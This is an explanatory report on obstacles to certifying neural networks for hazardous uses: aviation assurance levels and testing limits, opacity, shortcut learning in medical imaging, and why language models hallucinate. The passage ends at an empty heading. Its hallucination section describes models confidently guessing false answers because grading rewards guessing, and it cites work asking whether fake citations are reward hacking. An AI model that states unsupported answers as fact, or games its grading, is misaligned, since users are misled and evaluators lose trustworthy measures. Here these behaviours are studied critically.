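# Opacity, hallucination and computing cost as obstacles to certifying neural networks for hazardous uses

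## What certifying a safety-critical system requires

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause major damage. Flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, radiation therapy machines and anti-lock brakes are examples. For many such systems, an authority must approve the design before the public depends on it. Certification is that authority's formal finding, based on evidence, that the system meets its safety requirements. Over several decades, engineers and regulators worked out what should count as evidence, first for machinery and then for software that people write line by line. Developers now want to use neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, in medical imaging, driving and avionics, but the established kinds of evidence are poorly suited to them.

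Neural networks face three main obstacles to certification. Opacity is the lack of an explanation people can understand for a network's outputs, which leaves an assessor little to inspect. Hallucination is an output that passes for fact, or for a measured object, but is not supported by the input, the data or the world, such as a pedestrian reported on an empty road. Computing cost becomes an obstacle when running or checking a network takes more computation than a certified system allows.

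### Neural networks

A neural network is a function built from layers of units. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera image. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum x through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), so positive sums pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. With inputs 0.5 and 2, weights 1.2 and −0.4 and a constant of zero, the sum is −0.2 and the unit outputs 0. If the second weight were −0.1, the unit would output 0.4. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer gives the answer, perhaps one score for "pedestrian" and another for "empty road".

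A training algorithm, not a person, sets the weights. It runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the errors with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them, many times over. A large network has millions or billions of weights. Training rarely brings the loss to zero. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, points out that even zero loss on the training examples guarantees nothing about new images. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, an ordinary network always returns the same output for the same input, so randomness in operation is usually not the problem.

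### Hazards and assurance levels

Approval starts with the harm a system could do. The National Academies committee defines safety risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. In hazard analysis, engineers list the ways the system could cause harm, estimate the severity and probability of each, and add safeguards until the risk falls below that level.

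In aviation, this procedure uses numerical limits. Engineers identify the failure conditions of an aeroplane, such as the loss of all pitch control, and sort them by severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a permitted frequency for each class. The table below lists the rates from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) alongside the design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous development must be.

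| DAL | Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
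| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less (for reference; no calculation required) |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |

These rates apply to failure conditions of the aeroplane, not to individual pieces of software. At the top level, the design must also ensure that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Designers therefore rely on redundancy. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

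The figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from rough estimates. When British regulators certified Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a target of one per ten million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each. The FAA has kept these numbers because airliners' safety in service has remained acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 0.1 probability of at least one such failure in 30 years.

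Other industries grade their systems similarly. General industrial equipment is graded from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (safety integrity levels), and cars from ASIL A to ASIL D. For the most critical grades, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) gives a failure rate of the same order of magnitude as aviation's, roughly one dangerous failure in 114,000 years of operation.

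### From written requirements to tested code

These rates are hard to apply to software because its faults are design mistakes, present in every copy from the first day, rather than the result of wear. Developers can find such mistakes in simple equipment by exhaustive testing and inspection. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex or highly integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states they could be in, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. For those systems it allows development assurance instead, a disciplined process for minimizing errors that is stricter where a malfunction could do more harm.

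For aircraft software the process usually comes from DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 alongside a European equivalent, ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence a developer should be able to show. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that the system safety assessment, which determines the software's level, takes place before anyone applies DO-178C.

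Everything then depends on written requirements. An invented example is that the display shall show a warning within one second if two altimeters differ by more than 200 feet. Developers break this into lower-level requirements precise enough to program from, write the code, and record which lines fulfil which requirement. Traceability is the ability to follow those records in both directions. An assessor can trace requirements to code to find functions that nobody implemented, and trace code back to requirements to find code that nobody asked for and that might do something unexpected in flight. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* dates two-way traceability to the previous edition, DO-178B.

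Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not the code, so the tests may leave parts of the program unexecuted. Structural coverage analysis measures how much of the code the tests execute. According to an FAA report, it is used to assess how complete the requirements-based tests are and to help show that the program contains no unintended function. LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, distinguishes three measures. Statement coverage means that every executable statement has run at least once. Decision coverage means that every branching point has evaluated to both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) means that each condition within a decision has been shown to change the outcome on its own. Level C software needs statement coverage, Level B adds decision coverage, and Level A adds MC/DC.

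An example shows how much stricter the last measure is. Suppose a program raises the wing spoilers if the wheels are on the ground and either the left or the right lever is armed. One test in which the spoilers rise can execute every statement, and a second in which they stay down completes decision coverage. MC/DC takes four tests:

- wheels on the ground, left lever armed: the spoilers rise;
- wheels in the air, left lever armed: they stay down, which isolates the effect of the wheels;
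- wheels on the ground, neither lever armed: they stay down, which isolates the left lever;
- wheels on the ground, right lever armed: they rise, which isolates the right lever when set against the third test.

Testing every combination of the three conditions here would take eight runs, and each further condition doubles that number. MC/DC can need as few as one more test than there are conditions, but it is still expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, reported an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. MC/DC is useful only where a program's logic is in its branches, and hardly any of a neural network's logic is.

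Developers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power may also have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a safety case is usually built. The developer starts with a main claim, for example that an aircraft's control system is acceptably safe, and divides it into smaller claims about components, processes and operating conditions. The developer then backs each smaller claim with evidence, such as test results or proofs, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. The stated use matters because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For the same reason, the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) put explicit claims first among its recommendations.

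Lee and colleagues argue that classical safety cases depend on predictability, meaning that engineers know how the components behave, have analysed the hazards, and can check the system against fixed requirements. With modern AI systems, developers discover many capabilities only after training. Lee and colleagues are mainly concerned with large generative models, whose uses are open-ended. A small network that does one job in a cockpit avoids some of these problems, but its developers also have to experiment to find out what it has learned.

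### Why testing alone cannot show the highest level

A certification authority cannot ignore the development process and rely on testing the finished product, because nobody can test long enough to confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is then e^(−λn). If it does run for n hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which so clean a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

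e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

For this bound to reach 10⁻⁹, n must be about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years, with no failure in any of them. The test conditions would also have to match real operation, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout. A less strict target of 10⁻⁵ requires 300,000 hours, which a hundred copies can accumulate in about four months.

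Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long testers would wait on average to see a single failure. Their target was slightly stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The wait was 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it. They showed that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for n hours without failing has an even chance of running for another n. Establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of running without failure. That is a third of the earlier figure because that figure required 95% confidence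 rather than an even chance.

Both papers examined ways around this barrier. Faster testing helps only where a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli put the testing time at 1.3 years for a program that handles one input a day and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, but a flight control system takes ten or more inputs every second. Another idea is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Applied to data from a real debugging experiment, that method required removing 23 faults from one program, and finding the last would have taken 340,000 years.

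Redundancy works well for hardware but is less effective for software. Several teams can write the same program separately and have the versions vote, but the gain in reliability can be calculated only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. In practice, testing also can't detect small departures from independence. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

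Littlewood and Strigini extended their scepticism to the development process. If a method has produced n successes in n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability that the next project will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which is well short of near-certainty. The objection also applies to DO-178C, because following its process does not demonstrate any particular failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's drafters, who declined to give guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because the available methods did not yield "results in which confidence can be placed".

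The safety record of commercial aviation supports this approach. In 2022 the fatality risk in commercial jet aviation was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies committee translates into one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Pilots, maintenance and redundant hardware also contribute to that figure, so it does not prove that any single program meets 10⁻⁹. It is evidence for the whole regime, which includes software with written requirements and traceable code. An applicant who wants to replace such software with a neural network cannot simply rely on that record.

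### Where neural networks break the pattern

Because testing has limits, developers of conventional software also provide evidence about its requirements, design and code. Much of that evidence is missing for a neural network, because the training examples specify the intended function only implicitly and no written requirement corresponds to any particular weight. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues count this "black box" nature among the most notorious obstacles to meeting current safety standards.

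The National Academies committee describes the wider problem through five properties of machine learning:

- Its outputs are statistical estimates, with errors that training rarely eliminates.
- Nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and for images even defining that coverage is hard, since every image lies far from every other in raw pixels.
- Existing methods have difficulty recognising when a new input falls outside it.
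- The internals are hard to understand, so engineers cannot inspect them for gaps and errors.
- Small deliberate changes to an input can cause large mistakes. A picture of a school bus, altered in ways the human eye misses, led the image classifier AlexNet to label it an ostrich.

This list includes opacity, and the difficulties with unfamiliar inputs help explain hallucination. The list leaves out computing cost, although it determines whether the hardware can run a network or a safeguard around one.

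The committee compares an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on the standard image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems must meet. The comparison is loose, because the first figure counts errors per image and the second counts failures over time, and a single misread image need not endanger anyone. A camera system that classified ten images a second with a 5% error rate would make 1,800 mistakes an hour, and a sound design would have to remain safe despite nearly all of them. The committee considers this gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone, and concludes that designers must build systems that make safe decisions despite substantial uncertainty about what their sensors detect.

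Many current safety standards do not address machine learning directly, some forbid certain uses of it, and the bodies responsible have only begun to write new rules. The committee's leading finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which they will have to reconcile before neural networks can deliver the promised performance and safety.

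## Why the behaviour of a neural network cannot be read from its weights

An assessor of conventional software can read the source code, find the lines that fulfil a requirement and judge whether they are right. An assessor given every weight of a neural network still cannot tell by reading them what the network will do with the next input. This breaks every link in the chain of evidence from the written requirement to the finished test.

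### Requirements, traces and tests

Developers use machine learning when nobody can write the requirement in enough detail, for instance which arrangements of pixels make up a runway. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, describes this as a change from deduction to induction. A training algorithm derives rules from examples instead of programmers writing them, so the specification has to cover the data and the training process as well as the code. Any unintended pattern in the examples also becomes part of the specification.

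Developers can still set a requirement for the network as a whole, such as a minimum share of runways detected, but they cannot divide it into smaller requirements and assign each one to particular weights. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, lists this loss of traceability among the main hurdles. Records can show which data and which training run produced a given version of a network, but not which part of it does what. Because assessors cannot trace weights back to requirements, they lose one way of finding functions that nobody asked for.

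Structural coverage, the other way, looks for code that the tests never execute, but a network has no such code. Its program is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the nonlinear function, and every input passes through all of it. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can reach 100% coverage. A good network differs from a dangerous one in its weights, which coverage does not measure.

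SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance was not sufficient on its own.

### A network with nine numbers

A very small network shows where the rule goes. Suppose that it has to perform the altimeter check used earlier as an example of a written requirement: warn the crew if two altimeters differ by more than 200 feet. The inputs a and b are the two readings in hundreds of feet. There are two hidden units and one output:

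h₁ = max(0, 0.8a − 0.8b)

h₂ = max(0, −2.5a + 2.5b)

y = 1.25h₁ + 0.4h₂ − 2

The display shows a warning if y is greater than zero. Counting the constants, two of which are zero, the network consists of nine numbers. Three tests give these results:

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 | Warning |
| 47 | 50 | 0 | 7.5 | 1 | Warning |
| 50 | 49 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | No warning |

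All three are correct, and algebra shows that the network is always correct. When a is larger, y equals 1.25 × 0.8 × (a − b) − 2, which is a − b − 2. When b is larger, y equals 0.4 × 2.5 × (b − a) − 2, which is b − a − 2. So y is positive exactly when the readings differ by more than two hundred feet.

No single weight contains that rule. The −2 at the end represents the 200-foot limit only because 1.25 × 0.8 and 0.4 × 2.5 both equal 1. If an engineer doubles both of the 0.8s and halves the 1.25, the network's behaviour does not change. Infinitely many sets of weights compute this function, and training could end at any of them.

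Now suppose that training had produced 0.81 instead of 0.8 as the weight on a in the first unit. The network still passes all three tests. But when both altimeters read 30,000 feet, h₁ is 243 − 240 = 3, y is 1.75, and the crew gets a false warning. The same happens whenever the altimeters agree on an altitude above 16,000 feet. The value 0.81 is wrong only in relation to the weight beside it.

The three tests also achieve full MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure. Together they drive each hidden unit's sum both above and below zero and make the final comparison come out both ways, which is sufficient because each of these decisions has only one condition. Conventional code can also pass full coverage with a wrong number in it, but a reviewer can compare the line of code with its requirement and see that the limit is wrong.

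The algebra worked because a ReLU unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Two units have at most four patterns, but a hundred units, given enough inputs, can have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A medical network from 2018, described below, had 6,963,081 parameters and took images of 224 by 224 pixels. Anyone with a copy of such a network can work out the formula for one image, but that formula has a coefficient for each of 50,176 pixels, and the next image may need a different formula. A single pixel, unlike an altimeter reading, has no meaning on its own, and one hidden unit in a large network may help represent several unrelated features.

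### Secrecy, expertise and scale

People call a system opaque for different reasons, which need different remedies. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three reasons. A company or government may keep the system secret, the people affected may lack the training to read code, or the system may be so large, and its way of fitting data so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

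Certification deals fairly well with the first two, because an authority can refuse approval until the applicant discloses the design, and it can employ people who understand it. Neither step helps with scale. Guidelines for medical prediction models, for example, urge researchers to report every variable and coefficient, which the developers of the 2018 network considered incompatible with deep learning. Printing all 6,963,081 of the network's numbers would not have helped readers say what it had learned.

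### Shortcut learning

The practical danger is that a network performs well for a reason that will not hold in use. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on an accessible cue that does not represent the intended relation, so that the model fails when the cue disappears or changes. In certification terms, a shortcut is an unintended function, which backward traces and coverage analysis are meant to find.

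Chest X-rays provided the best-known early cases. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new patients from those institutions, but only 0.815 in Indiana.

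Much of the higher figure reflected which hospital an image came from and had little to do with the lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where knowing the hospital could not help. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

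A network's ability to detect the hospital does not prove that it uses the hospital to diagnose pneumonia. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* also makes this distinction. Zech and colleagues provided stronger evidence by controlling the link between hospital and pneumonia in an experiment. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both institutions had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on patients from those institutions and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on patients from those institutions and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana results are imprecise, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but a stronger link clearly raised the AUC at the training institutions without improving it in Indiana.

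The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Developers in a hurry took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Its AUC fell from 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources to 0.76 on images from Spain, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. Training on the Spanish images, where both groups came from one region, did not solve the problem, as the AUC fell from 0.995 on held-out Spanish images to 0.70 on images from the first dataset. Simpler models showed the same gap.

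To see what the network was using, DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray, leaving the lungs in both images unchanged. For the negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. The network had also learned some real signs of disease in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues attributed only a minority of its performance to them.

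Models have improved greatly since then, but the problem persists in a different form. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models that answer written questions about pictures, including recent versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini 4. They digitally removed the lesion from each of 219 scans and asked the models whether it was present. The models had been correct on 83% to 89% of images that showed a lesion, but they still reported one on 41% to 62% of the erased images. None reported a lesion when shown a blank picture, so the answers depended on something else in the scan and not only on the wording of the question.

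Incomplete erasure explains part of this. Two medical specialists examined 36 of the edited images and still saw the finding in 16. But on the 20 they accepted as clean, the nine models still reported the finding 43% of the time. Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images, which lowered its rate of reporting erased findings on the full set to 9.6%. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, with and without a polyp, that model was no better than the original. A further version, also trained on unedited frames, did improve on the original.

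Some systems use the picture even less. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced each X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Three systems changed none of their previously correct answers, while four changed about half.

Shortcuts also occur outside medicine, and people cannot always see them. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) compressed everyday photographs using a different setting for each category, which left faint traces in the pixels. They varied how consistently the setting matched the category. The more consistent the match, the more the trained networks depended on the traces. Their accuracy fell on ordinary test photographs but rose on those with the same artificial link. An engineer who takes test images from the same source as the training images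 would therefore mistake the shortcut for an improvement. Blurring the training images and altering their colours greatly reduced the dependence, which suggests that developers can weaken a shortcut without first identifying it.

### Whether proven performance is enough

Some medical ethicists object that this concern about opacity is overstated. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain after decades of use. Clinical trials justified relying on such treatments without an explanation. Explanations can even mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. These ethicists conclude that an authority should ask how accurate a network is compared with the alternatives.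 If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, and the model misses a tumour, they argue that the patient has been harmed without any benefit in return.

The same argument applies to people. A radiologist often cannot say exactly what made a shadow look suspicious, and regulators license pilots without examining how their brains produce decisions. A network is easier to test than human judgement because engineers can run it on thousands of recorded cases and get the same answers each time.

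The objection is right that an explanation cannot replace a test, but a test establishes performance only under the conditions it covers, and someone has to choose those conditions. The altimeter network with the faulty weight passed all three of its tests, none of them above 5,000 feet, but would have given a false warning at 30,000 feet. Supporters of the objection accept this limit and want authorities to approve each system only for the tasks and settings in which developers have validated it. But a setting can change in ways nobody thought to record. Zech and colleagues found that their network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards with 100% accuracy. They discovered only by looking through the images that the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one manufacturer's scanner stored its images with black and white reversed. A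 hospital that replaces a scanner may therefore use the network outside the validated conditions without knowing it.

Testing at more hospitals helps only to a degree, because some shortcuts work at new hospitals too, as DeGrave and colleagues warned. A network can recognise a patient's sex or position from an X-ray almost anywhere. If infection rates differ between these groups, it can score well on data from other hospitals without detecting the disease.

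How much this matters depends on the failure rate an authority will tolerate. A trial can compare a diagnostic network with radiologists, because both make errors often enough to count. For catastrophic failures in an aeroplane, the permitted rate is far too low for any test to confirm. Authorities accept conventional software at that level partly because engineers can inspect it, so an applicant who gives up inspection has to replace it with something else.

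The comparison with pilots is also less favourable to neural networks than it looks. Examiners have long experience of how people fail, and they can question a candidate about the reasons for a decision. Airlines also put two pilots in the cockpit, who will seldom make the same mistake at the same time. But copies of one network on a fleet of aircraft share every flaw, so the same unfamiliar input will produce the same error in all of them.

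## What hallucination is and why neural networks do it

When an input does not contain enough information for a correct answer, most neural networks produce an answer anyway. The result can be a hallucination, an unsupported output that looks like a correct one. People can see when a scan is blurred or a sentence is garbled, but they may not be able to tell that a blood vessel in a scan is invented, because it can be as sharp as a real one.

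### Four forms of hallucination

The harm depends on what the network produces and who acts on it. The invented cases in this table illustrate the four main forms.

| System | What the network invents | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A false statement, such as a torque setting that appears in no manual | A mechanic overtightens a bolt, which later cracks in flight |
| Speech recogniser | Words that nobody spoke | A drug the patient never took enters the medical record |
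| Camera system | An object that is not there | A car brakes hard on an empty motorway and a lorry hits it from behind |
| Image reconstruction | A structure the body does not contain, or healthy tissue where there is a lesion | Needless surgery, or an untreated tumour |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucinations that contradict the input from those that contradict the training data or the outside world. The vision models that reported lesions after researchers had erased them from the scans contradicted their input. A reviewer can catch such an error by comparing the output with the scan, but needs an outside source to catch the second kind, such as the maintenance manual for a wrong torque setting.

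*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, is the best-known study of invented speech. It used the 2023 version of OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that impairs speech. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful in themselves, for example because they added violence to an innocent account. They were more common for people who paused longer while speaking. Whisper predicts each word from the sound and the words before it, so during a silence it relies almost entirely on the earlier words. The 1% figure comes from a tool that is now three years old, so it is a poor guide to how often current tools invent speech.

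### Why language models state falsehoods

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Further training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions.

False statements in the training text can cause false answers. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology proved that pretraining would lead to errors even if the text contained no errors. Their proof links the task of producing statements to the task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones.

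Take all plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model produces a statement from E. For the sorting task, an examiner draws half the statements from the training distribution, all of them valid, and half at random from E. The examiner counts a statement as accepted if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as rejected otherwise. If err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements sorted wrongly, then

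err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training distribution gives them.

Suppose, for example, that the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. One date is valid and 364 are errors, and the model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the examiner rejects every date. It sorts all the errors correctly and all the valid statements wrongly, so err_iiv is one half. It accepts no statements, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

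The factor of 2 arises because an error that the examiner wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. If the examiner instead wrongly rejects valid statements, a calibrated model must still give rejected statements as much total probability as the training distribution does. Each valid statement among them can have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of that total goes to errors.

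Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large because its output would no longer resemble the text it learned from. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. A lookup table with a calculator attached never hallucinates if it declines every question it cannot answer. Their bound applies to models fitted closely to a body of text.

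### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues used Alan Turing's result that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once estimates the probability that the next one will be new. A birdwatcher with 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once, should expect about a 20% chance that the next bird is a new species.

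In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, N is the number of examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the second and third terms together take off only about one percentage point. For the capitals of countries, which appear many times, s is close to zero and the bound allows a model to make no errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong.

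The bound does not explain every falsehood. Invented references have been a prominent form of hallucination even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the work. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Poor representation also explains why models have miscounted letters. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It received the word in chunks such as "EEP" and not letter by letter. A related model counted correctly after first spelling out the word.

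### Grading that rewards guessing

Training after pretraining removes many of these errors, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist partly because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

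Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors. Its accuracy was slightly lower, though, so a developer who chose between them on accuracy would have picked o4-mini, which hallucinated more.

Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

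p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p − t, so answering has a higher expected score than declining exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected scores for models with 60% and 95% confidence.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
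| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

For hazardous uses the threshold would be much higher. If a wrong drug dose does a million times as much harm as a right one does good, t is about 0.999999. Testers would need about three million correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model's answers are that reliable, by the same 3/n rule that makes flight software hard to test.

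To test whether the grading scheme matters in practice, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the questions stated a reward for declining equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

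### Whether incentives are the cause

This experiment shows that ordinary grading discourages a useful safeguard, but not that grading caused the models to hallucinate. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of models that write out long chains of reasoning, treats rewards for answering as one of five hypotheses. It calls for randomised experiments in which only the reward differs and researchers measure both hallucinations and unnecessary refusals on the same questions.

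*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has no mechanism for detecting that information is missing, so better incentives could never produce perfectly reliable refusals. In its experiments, an external "Oracle" decided which answers could pass, and no false answers got through. This is evidence for external checks, but it doesn't show how far different training could reduce hallucination without them, which may matter more to a safety engineer than perfection. Researchers have also traced some refusals and false answers to a mechanism inside one language model, which a later section describes.

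*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses classical results about what computers can decide to show that a system guaranteed to avoid wrong answers by refusing some questions may have to sharply limit which questions it answers. The result is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much this would limit a practical system.

### Rates in current models

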